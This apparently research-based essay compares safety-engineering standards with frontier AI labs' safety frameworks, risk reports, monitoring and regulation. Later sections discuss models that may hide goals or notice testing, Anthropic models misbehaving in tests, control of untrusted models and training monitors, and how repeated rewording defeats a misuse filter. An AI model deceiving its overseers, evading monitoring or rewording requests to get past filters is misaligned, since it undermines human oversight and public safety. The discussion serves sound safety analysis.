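Far more teams work under ISO 26262 than under ISO/PAS 8800, even though it fits learned components worse, because customers expect it and carmakers fear lawsuits. ISO/PAS 8800 covers training data and learned behaviour, the subjects on which engineers had found ISO 26262 least helpful. The Chalmers participants described interest in ISO/PAS 8800 but no formal adoption, and Perforce's survey found that interest in adopting it had fallen. This suggests that poor fit is not the main reason teams ignore the standards.

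Comparing the two documents is a little unfair because ISO 26262 has had since 2011 to become normal practice, while ISO/PAS 8800 has had two years and is already due for revision. Many companies may be waiting for the full standard, and uptake could rise once it appears, even if no law requires it.

The evidence so far suggests that a standard written for AI does little by itself to raise uptake. It removes a good excuse for not following a standard, and it gives customers a suitable one to ask for. A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector could already require ISO/PAS 8800 in the contract, and the supplier would then have the same reason to follow it as it has for following ISO 26262.

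## Do the standards make products safer?

Safety standards probably make products somewhat safer, but nobody has measured by how much. There is reasonable evidence that structured hazard analysis helps people find problems in a design. There is much weaker evidence that conforming to a whole standard prevents injuries, and some of the strongest doubts come from safety researchers. If those doubts are justified, a machine learning team that ignores ISO 26262 may be giving up less safety than the standard's supporters assume.

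### What the sceptics say

In May 2014, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway held a workshop on how to find out whether standards for safety-critical software work. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they conclude that "little is known" about this, or even about what it would mean for a standard to work. They describe relying on an untested standard as an experiment in which developers build the software and only later learn whether it is safe. The experiment is unplanned because companies and regulators rarely collect the right data along the way.

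Graydon and Holloway call aviation's safety record excellent, but they think present knowledge is too limited to say whether the standards work. This is hard to determine partly because a standard could help in quite different ways. It could catch mistakes before release, teach developers good habits, or keep incompetent companies out of the market. It could also let an assessor refuse a product until the company improves it, in which case vague wording would matter less than a good assessor.

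Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, the standards mostly benefit weaker teams, and a study of well-run companies would miss that benefit.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is activity mainly meant to manage safety, such as audits and hazard meetings, from the "safety of work", which is the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. An organisation can rarely demonstrate that it has prevented injuries, so it shows auditors evidence of activity instead, such as an FMEA with 200 rows.

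This is a theoretical model, so it doesn't measure how much safety work is useless. Rae and Provan accept that some of it prevents injuries. They add that even the useless part may be necessary, because an organisation that did none couldn't convince outsiders to let it operate. Their paper appeared in a journal that covers all kinds of workplace safety, and software design may differ. But Rae and his co-authors later saw no fundamental difference between studying people who program aircraft and studying people who build fences.

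Martelaro and colleagues make a related claim in their review of earlier research, that regulation drives most professional hazard analysis. They cite *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020), which makes a broader claim, that safety practitioners are "guided more by standards and legislation than by either theory or evidence". Rae and colleagues cite two studies for this, an ethnography of safety professionals and a study of how people in occupational health and safety use research, neither of which is a survey of hazard analysis.

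The narrower claim may still be true. The practitioners Martelaro and colleagues interviewed did say that formal analysis was mainly found in regulated industries. But that claim only explains why teams do the analysis, not whether it works. A team that does it only because a regulator requires it may still end up with a safer product.

### Why accident counts settle so little

It is hard to tell whether a standard makes products safer by comparing accidents at companies that follow it with accidents at companies that don't, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a standard halves the accident rate, and over ten years we expect four accidents in a group of companies without it and two in an equally large group with it. The group with the standard would still have at least as many accidents as the other about 27% of the time, by chance. Researchers would need about 70 accidents across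 the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

The companies would also differ in other ways. Suppose the standard does nothing, but careful companies have a 1% chance of an accident and careless ones a 5% chance. If 80 of 100 careful companies conform and only 20 of 100 careless ones do, the result looks like this:

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected accidents |
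|---|---|---|---|
| Conform | 80 | 20 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 |
| Don't conform | 20 | 80 | 0.2 + 4.0 = 4.2 |

Graydon and Holloway reject the argument that standards must work because the industries that use them are safe. Companies that conform to a standard, they suggest, could have less than half as many accidents as other companies even if the standard contributed nothing.

Comparisons over time have similar problems. Aviation, for example, has changed its aircraft, pilot training and maintenance along with its software rules, and it has no comparable group of airliners with uncertified software. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents. Results also depend on engineers' skills, management and tools, and companies interpret the same standard differently. Counting bugs doesn't fully solve the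 problem either, because there are few to count. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that safety-critical software has to be so good that nobody expects the final checks to reveal any faults.

### What the records of aviation and medical devices show

Aviation has the most impressive record. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) examines the standard that governed aircraft software from 1992. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service when Daniels wrote, and investigators had not attributed the loss of any of them in passenger service to software failure. Daniels, who worked for a company that verifies such software, called this "comforting and surprising" and found no public data that could explain it.

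The record of such a large fleet rules out the possibility that companies following DO-178B regularly ship coding errors that destroy aircraft. But some of the credit belongs to pilots, who can take over when an automated system fails, whereas a driverless car has nobody to do so. When a faulty unit that supplied flight data disrupted the flight of a Boeing 777, the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally.

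The record also depends on what counts as software failure. Engineers use DO-178B to check whether software meets its requirements, and other processes to check whether those requirements are safe. In most of the computer-related incidents Daniels discusses, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, came after his paper and broadly fit this pattern. In each crash, flight control software responded to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down, largely as Boeing had designed it to. A count of "software failures" might leave those crashes out, although a better analysis of the design could have prevented them.

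The evidence from medical devices is weaker. The number of devices has grown quickly, so reports of harm could rise even if each device became safer. Failures in hospitals also depend on how well staff maintain the equipment. Luxardo, Tase and colleagues (2026), in *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, mention failure rates as high as 58% for high-risk devices in their earlier hospital studies, but link such failures to inadequate maintenance and limited competence. A device could fail because a hospital never serviced it, even if the manufacturer followed ISO 14971 carefully.

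Luxardo and colleagues also show how little research exists. They read 147 documents on device risk management in full, and only 12 met their criteria. ISO 14971 was the only regulatory document that explicitly set out a structured process. The other 11 were publications that mostly proposed or recommended methods, and the reviewers identified no single best practice.

### Experiments on hazard analysis

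Researchers can test parts of a standard more easily than the whole. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three hazard analysis techniques: STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 21 University of Stuttgart students, all with some experience of embedded software, to three groups of seven. They gave the students step-by-step instructions and the design documents for a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

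The students found more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with the two older methods, but they took longer. They rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. This is good evidence that the choice of method affects what a beginner finds. It's weaker evidence about safety, because the measure was the number of requirements, and ten minor requirements can matter less than one that stops a train door from closing on a passenger. The experiment also had no group that brainstormed without a method, so it can't show how much any of the methods adds to ordinary careful thought.

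Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison in which Nancy Leveson, who created STPA, and her colleagues applied it to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson's team found hazards that aviation's recommended process had missed, particularly ones involving software and people. A method's inventor is likely to apply it unusually well, so other engineers might find fewer hazards.

Rae and colleagues see this as a problem with the whole field. Researchers typically invent a method, demonstrate it on an example they have chosen, and treat its popularity as proof that it works. Rae and colleagues would prefer studies of ordinary practitioners using a method on real projects.

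### STPA at Google

Google comes closer to that, because its site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, began using STPA on the company's own services in 2020 without any legal duty to. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, reports that each analysis took some weeks of engineers' time. Across all the analyses, the engineers found hundreds of possible system failures before any of them caused an outage.

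Their main example is a program that reduces a service's computing allowance when the service consistently uses less than it has. In 2021 the program received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated an allowance far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system sent no warning of the pending cut, which took effect and caused a significant outage. STPA directs engineers to this sort of flaw because it makes them ask what happens if a controller gets wrong information, or if nobody is informed at all. The flaw would have been easier to find after the outage, though, and the article doesn't make clear whether the analysis came before it.

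*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives a better example, from Google Maps. Outside organisations send Google lists of closed roads. Under the proposed design, a program would compare each new list with the previous one and send only the changes to the map. If the message "25th Street closed" got lost, the program would not resend it, because 25th Street would be on both lists at the next comparison. The map would go on showing the street as open, even though every component had worked as designed. The engineers found the flaw from the design documents alone. The analysis took 26 hours of their time, and they estimate that fixing the flaw after launch would have taken months.

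The estimate is coarse and comes from people who teach STPA at Google. None of the accounts gives outage rates before and after Google adopted the method, or reports what the same engineers would have found in 26 hours of ordinary design review. The losses in these examples are mostly outages and lost trust rather than injuries. But Google has kept paying for STPA although it doesn't have to use it, and its staff were still teaching the method alongside MIT in March 2026.

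Voluntary use has been limited even at Google. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that registration for a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. Spacecraft examples had impressed earlier classes but seemed irrelevant to people who wrote only software. Google has since turned to short tutorials and recorded lessons with homework, so that engineers start analysing their own systems as they learn.

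### How a standard turns into paperwork

Paper compliance best explains how a sensible standard could fail to make a product safer. Suppose a company finishes an app that calculates insulin doses, then hires a consultant to write the risk file. The consultant lists "wrong dose" as a hazard, gives "the user reads the instructions" as the control, and rates the remaining risk as acceptable. The file now links a hazard to a control, but the app hasn't changed. If the developers had done the analysis before writing the code, they might have capped the dose.

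The file can even do harm if people believe it, because a manager who thinks the risk is under control may refuse to pay for a second check. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) cites the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. An independent review after the crash found the Nimrod's safety case worthless.

No study seems to have measured which conditions make paper compliance likely, but several are fairly easy to infer. It is likely when the assessor sees the documents and not the engineering, because good documents are then enough to pass. It is also likely when analysis is done late. Car engineers in the Chalmers interviews complained about late analysis and about claims of conformance that had little to support them.

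Another condition is that the people who do the safety work can't change the product. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that safety professionals concentrated on administration and on demonstrating safety to others, and had organisational difficulty changing physical conditions. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Many of the professionals couldn't say what a particular task was meant to achieve. They were not software engineers, but a machine learning company that hands its risk file to a compliance department could easily end up with the same problem.

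A strict rule can also discourage improvement. Rae and colleagues report that practitioners commonly complain, "I would like to improve safety, but then I would be non-compliant". This is less of a problem with standards such as DO-178C, which allows alternative methods if the certifier agrees, although a cautious company may not propose one.

### Which parts have the best support

Structured hazard analysis during design is the best-supported part of the standards, and the only part backed by both a controlled experiment and an account of voluntary use at a large software company. Both concern STPA, one method of hazard analysis, and both measured problems found rather than injuries prevented. A team that finds and fixes a serious flaw before launch has very probably made its product safer, so this gap in the evidence is fairly small.

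Some evidence also supports testing software against its requirements. Daniels considers this a strength of DO-178B, because very few aviation incidents seem to have come from software that failed to meet its requirements. Such testing helps less with a learned component, since nobody can fully specify what the component should do.

The case for change control rests more on logic than on data. If a team tests one version of its software and ships another, the test results may not apply to what customers receive. Graydon and Holloway use this example to argue that a standard can require every practice known to be necessary and still not be sufficient.

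The idea that a higher grade of rigour produces safer software has less support. McDermid proposes checking whether higher levels in a standard reduce uncertainty more than lower ones, and suspects that some standards would fail. Daniels cites a 2003 report on software for a military transport aircraft, in which automated analysis found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A, the strictest level of DO-178B, and Level B. Many anomalies are harmless, and Level A may help in ways that such analysis can't detect. But the extra work is expensive, and companies have little public evidence of its benefits.

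Safety cases have the least evidence behind them relative to how much regulators rely on them. After more than 20 years of academic discussion, Rae and colleagues found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. The Nimrod review shows that a safety case can be worthless, but one example doesn't show that most are. A machine learning team with only a few days to spend on safety would therefore do better to analyse its hazards while it can still change the design than to write a polished safety case afterwards.

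## Which safety engineering practices have frontier labs taken up?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly adopted the parts of safety engineering that produce arguments and reports. They publish risk assessments, write documents that resemble safety cases and let some outsiders check them. They have adopted structured hazard analysis much less, although the evidence for it is better.

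Each of the largest labs has published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The frameworks cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They leave ordinary injuries, such as one caused by a wrong answer about a drug dose, to other policies. The frameworks show what the labs have committed to do, which may differ from what they do.

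### Three frameworks beside ISO 14971

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, last revised in 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building, reports Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. None of the three commits its company to ISO 14971, IEC 62304 or ISO 26262, but each has something for every main step of ISO 14971:

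| Step in ISO 14971 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Four threats: familiar chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Misuse (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation), automated AI research, AI that evades control |
| Set risk criteria in advance | Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | "Critical Capability Levels" |
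| Control the risks | Filters, access limits, security, monitoring | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security and release measures for each level |
| Judge the remaining risk | Risk Report, approved by the chief executive and a responsible officer | An internal group reviews the safeguards and company leaders decide | Internal review of a safety case once a model reaches a level |
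| Monitor in use | New Risk Report every three to six months | Monitoring of models and investigation of serious incidents | Revision of the safety case and safeguards if new evidence calls for it |

Lab practice most closely matches established safety engineering in how it handles remaining risk. Anthropic's policy requires it to estimate the risk that each threat still poses after safeguards, then judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Infusion pump makers do almost the same under ISO 14971. One difference is that patients who bear the risk of a pump usually also get the benefit, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who never used it.

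### A list of catastrophes instead of a search for hazards

The labs start from a short list of catastrophes they already worry about, whereas a medical manufacturer starts from the intended use and searches for anything that could hurt someone. Anthropic has to explain its criteria for choosing the threats, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an argument that its threat modelling is sufficient. But neither its policy nor the other two frameworks require a hazard analysis method such as FMEA or STPA.

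*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that no lab described a structured hazard analysis method in detail, and called for labs to publish the methods they use. The paper applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case in which a company uses safeguards to contain a model it doesn't trust, and derived a list of unsafe control actions. It concluded that STPA could find causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

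The same questions can be asked about a training run. One control action is to pause the run when a monitor raises an alarm. An STPA team would ask what happens if nobody pauses it, perhaps because the alarm goes off at three in the morning and each of two engineers assumes the other will respond. The model would keep training even though the monitor worked and nobody broke a rule. The paper analysed only one scenario and did not test the method inside a lab, so it provides stronger evidence that STPA can be applied to frontier AI than of how much a lab would gain from using it.

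In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a French nonprofit that promotes stronger risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set numerical limits on risk, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

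The researchers chose the criteria and their weights, and SaferAI has published its own model framework, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company does 35% of what it should. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The 52% figure is perhaps more useful because it depends only on existing practices. Much of the shortfall comes from labs not doing what their competitors already do.

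### Thresholds that measure ability, not risk

The labs base their thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that its Astra model was the first to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards.

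This kind of threshold works more like an ASIL in a car or a safety class in medical software than like a criterion for acceptable risk. It determines how careful the company must be, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer set the acceptable level of risk, so a lab that wrote down its own limit could satisfy that part of the standard even if outsiders thought the limit was too high.

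An ASIL also comes with a list of specific methods. Anthropic used to attach lists of required safeguards to its levels, but has stopped doing so for future levels because it found the lists too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. At the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, for instance, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make attackers significantly more likely to cause mass deaths. This gives engineers freedom to choose better safeguards, but Anthropic points out that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

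Setting a threshold in advance has proved difficult even when it covers only a model's abilities. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to be making overall progress dramatically faster, which the policy defines as double the normal rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two years' growth, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

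Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July version, AI that greatly speeds up research would not cross the threshold if other sources of progress slowed enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. That is a defensible reading, but a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it will struggle to convince outsiders that it would have chosen the same threshold from the start. Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons, so outsiders can judge for themselves.

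METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment of its own models. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### When rivals affect what counts as acceptable

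Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what other companies did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. GovAI thinks that admitting such constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments a company would not honour, but says the effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how competitors react.

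The change matters because a risk that exceeds a fixed limit can look small next to the risk other companies already create. Suppose other companies' models already create a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and one more lab would add 0.1 percentage points. That lab would be ten times over a limit of 0.01% per company, yet its contribution looks small compared with the existing 2%. Ten labs that reasoned this way would together add a full percentage point.

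Under ISO 14971, manufacturers also take the current state of the art into account when they set their criteria. Still, a pump maker couldn't justify a dangerous pump mainly by pointing out that its rivals' pumps were worse. Anthropic has put some limits on this argument. If it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead.

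### Risk Reports as safety cases

Anthropic's August Risk Report is the closest a frontier lab has come to publishing a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, supports its core argument with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports the latter with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training of the models in question and Anthropic's own tests. It also lists the argument's limitations, such as models realising more often than expected that they are being tested.

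The four narrower claims support the larger one more strongly if they rely on separate evidence. Two of them describe the problem as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Suppose someone starts by giving the problem a 50% probability, and each "unlikely" alone would lower that to 15% and each "somewhat unlikely" to 30%. If the evidence for each claim is independent, the four together lower the probability to about 0.6%. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that a model can't hide its goals from its testers, it stays close to 15%. Carmakers face the same difficulty when they combine a camera with a radar, but they can at least test the two sensors separately.

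OpenAI also wrote, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

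OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. A colleague outside the training team looks for flaws in the team's argument and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

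A safety case for a training run also avoids much of the difficulty of defining a model's intended use. A safety case needs a stated setting, and during training even a general-purpose model runs on known computers, with known tools and a known group of people in charge. The dissent report is a sensible addition because people who write a safety case for their own project tend to look for evidence that supports it. It is unclear whether these documents will prevent accidents, and research in older industries has found little evidence either way.

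### Controls, monitoring and reports of trouble

Some of the labs' controls now come with figures that an outsider could check. OpenAI's new monitoring examines every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed, and that OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. Under ISO 14971, the company would also have to verify that the control works and check whether it creates new risks. For example, staff could learn to ignore a monitor that raises hundreds of false alarms a day.

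OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the controls by stage. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) during research, tests and closely monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public. This is closer to ISO 14971's approach of managing risk throughout a product's life than to a single test before release.

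Under Anthropic's policy, once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, the company must either keep to that description or report the deviation, usually in the next report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such deviation, a long gap in the use of the filters, which the company disclosed in its August report. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives an update on these every quarter.

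The labs' public frameworks mostly lack traceability. A reader can trace a threat to a general type of safeguard, but usually not to a measurable requirement for that safeguard or to the test it passed. Labs may keep some of these details private, since they have good reason not to tell attackers exactly what their filters miss.

### Reviewers who can object but not refuse

In medicine, outside assessors matter partly because they can keep a product off the market. The labs' outside reviewers have good access but cannot do this. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. Its policy lets reviewers publish their disagreements but not confidential information, and the chief executive and the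 responsible officer still make the final decision.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits too much for readers to judge the report properly. Otherwise, the review is voluntary unless the Trust asks for one. Anthropic seems to have exceeded this minimum, since it says METR worked on several reviews of its reports over the past year. But METR's review of the August report came out on November 5, nearly three months after the report, whereas a notified body in Europe gives its verdict before a product goes on sale.

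About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't assess results, so Anthropic could pass it even if it misjudged a model.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 caught on

AI companies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, much more willingly than any product safety standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it to the standard. Google also has certificates, which cover its cloud services and Gemini in its office software. OpenAI announced certificates in 2025 for four security and privacy standards, including ISO 27001.

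ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It requires a company to define which activities the system covers, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside body checks that the system exists and that staff follow it. The certificate doesn't state that any model is safe. A certified company could still release a model that helps people make weapons, if it had assessed that risk by its own process and accepted it.

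This explains much of the standard's appeal. It suits a company whose models have thousands of uses because it doesn't require a separate analysis for each use. It also closely resembles ISO 27001, which technology companies already knew. Anthropic's October 2024 security plans, for instance, included a risk council that would follow an approach aligned with ISO 27001. Business customers also often ask suppliers for certificates before signing a contract, much as customers of the Irish software firms asked for ISO 9000.

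A frontier lab also has no obvious product safety standard to adopt instead, because no assessor could certify a general-purpose model as a medical device or a car. So the labs' preference for ISO/IEC 42001 isn't good evidence that they rejected something stricter. No study has separated these reasons, but they all suggest that companies adopt a standard when it is easy to apply and somebody wants to see the certificate. A management system can still be useful, since it gives someone the job of assessing risks, but a lab would have to add an FMEA or STPA.

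### Does the discipline transfer?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems, argues that the labs use the language of safety engineering without following its practices. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West write that societies decided how much risk they would accept from nuclear plants, and engineers then had to meet those limits. They argue that AI companies have instead set their own risk limits and replaced established methods and terms with vague alternatives, which the paper calls "safety revisionism". Khlaaf had earlier proposed that developers define the conditions in which an AI system will operate and assess its hazards under those conditions, as makers of self-driving cars do.

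Roel Dobbe, who published lessons from system safety for AI in 2022, objects that developers define the problem too narrowly. Dobbe and Wolters argue that technical fields tend to treat harm as a "bias" or "safety" flaw in the system's design. Technology companies then decide what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable, and the people affected have little say. Their fieldwork was in finance before the rise of chatbots, but the criticism also applies to frameworks in which a company chooses the threats, sets the thresholds and judges the result.

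Khlaaf's criticism is well supported on risk limits, because none of the three frameworks gives a numerical limit. Nuclear engineers, though, could calculate risks partly because they had records of how often pumps and valves failed. Nobody has comparable records of how often a person with a chatbot would succeed in making a biological weapon, so a lab that published a limit of one in a million might only be making its guesses look precise. The criticism is less convincing as a description of the documents from late 2026, which have structured arguments, named approvers and stated limitations.

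Some researchers think general-purpose models need a different approach altogether. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that such models can pose a threat through their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use. They side with people who would match different tools to different kinds of harm, against those who would apply existing controls to frontier AI with minor changes. The National Academies committee says that existing tools for software in safety systems may be adequate for some kinds of machine learning but not for generative AI. But it also wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe before it is widely used, instead of investigating after accidents.

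Deliberate misuse is the best reason to add to the older safety methods, because attackers can keep trying new approaches until one works, unlike an accidental fault such as a fogged camera lens in a car. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of requests for help with a weapon. Someone who asks once has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, but someone who tries 3,000 different wordings has a 95% chance, if each attempt is independent, and can then share the wording that worked. The failure rate that a team measures before release is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker will achieve.

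Misuse is a familiar problem in computer security, where established methods include having friendly experts try to break in, rewarding people who report flaws, and requiring that flaws be fixed. The labs already use many of these methods. Misuse is therefore a reason to combine safety engineering with security engineering, not to skip hazard analysis. The hazard analysis method STPA suits frontier labs particularly well because it doesn't need probabilities and covers the people who approve releases and answer alarms. Numerical targets such as those in ISO 26262 transfer much less well.

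### What the law now requires

Lawmakers have mostly made the labs' own practices legally required, so the laws call for documents like the labs' safety frameworks rather than conformance to a product standard. GovAI says these frameworks were a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

In the EU, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities have a high enough impact. The AI Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, Kierans and colleagues explain. The European Commission published a code of practice for such models in July 2025, which sets out a way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to identify and analyse systemic risks, decide in advance what makes them acceptable, apply safeguards, report to the EU's AI Office and generally use independent evaluators. They must report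 serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

The code is closer to the sequence of steps in ISO 14971 than anything the labs had written by the time it was published. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The code is meant to serve until harmonised European standards exist for these models, when developers will be able to rely on those instead.

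California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law doesn't name any specific standards, so a lab could probably comply by citing ISO/IEC 42001 without mentioning hazard analysis. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents, partly because its own policy doesn't use the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

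New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

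The audits' effect will depend on the standard auditors apply. If they check only whether a lab followed its own framework, a lab that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot, so labs may start to promise less. An agreed standard for frontier models would remove that incentive, but none exists yet.

American negligence law could also put pressure on the labs without a new statute. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can already carry legal weight, because courts consider whether precautions were reasonable, not only whether they were common. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo, so going without it breached the duty of care. A court might reason the same way about a lab that skipped a 26-hour hazard analysis before releasing a dangerous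 model. No case described here has tested that argument against a frontier lab.

The AI Act's strongest link to technical standards is in its postponed rules for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or hiring, where companies will be able to rely on harmonised standards. These rules apply to systems with particular uses, so they will fall mainly on companies that build products on frontier models.

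## What does this record imply for safety culture in frontier labs?

OpenAI's head of safety can veto a training run, and Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. Whether anyone uses these powers when a launch is due depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how it weighs safety against other goals. The record from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI gave up a launch after poor test results, and Anthropic gave up live internet access in its tests after its models misbehaved. But one incident at Anthropic took two months to come to light, and people who resigned from each company said that competition was taking priority over care.

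### How other industries judge a safety culture

The term "safety culture" came into use after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Companies often measure it with staff questionnaires, although employees may give the answers they think their managers want. An assessor can learn more from what people did when safety was expensive:

| Test | What an assessor looks for | Example from another industry |
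|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop work | Ordinary staff have stopped work, and nobody punished them for a false alarm | The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can suspend flights |
| Reporting without blame | People report their own honest mistakes | American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty |
| Action on reports | The organisation fixes the cause as well as the particular fault | Uber failed this test: its trainers knew about jaywalkers, but its software made no allowance for them |
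| Independence from the launch schedule | Safety staff don't depend on the people who have to meet the date | NASA failed this test before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 |

Pilots send their reports to NASA because they might not trust the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. The protection they get for reporting doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

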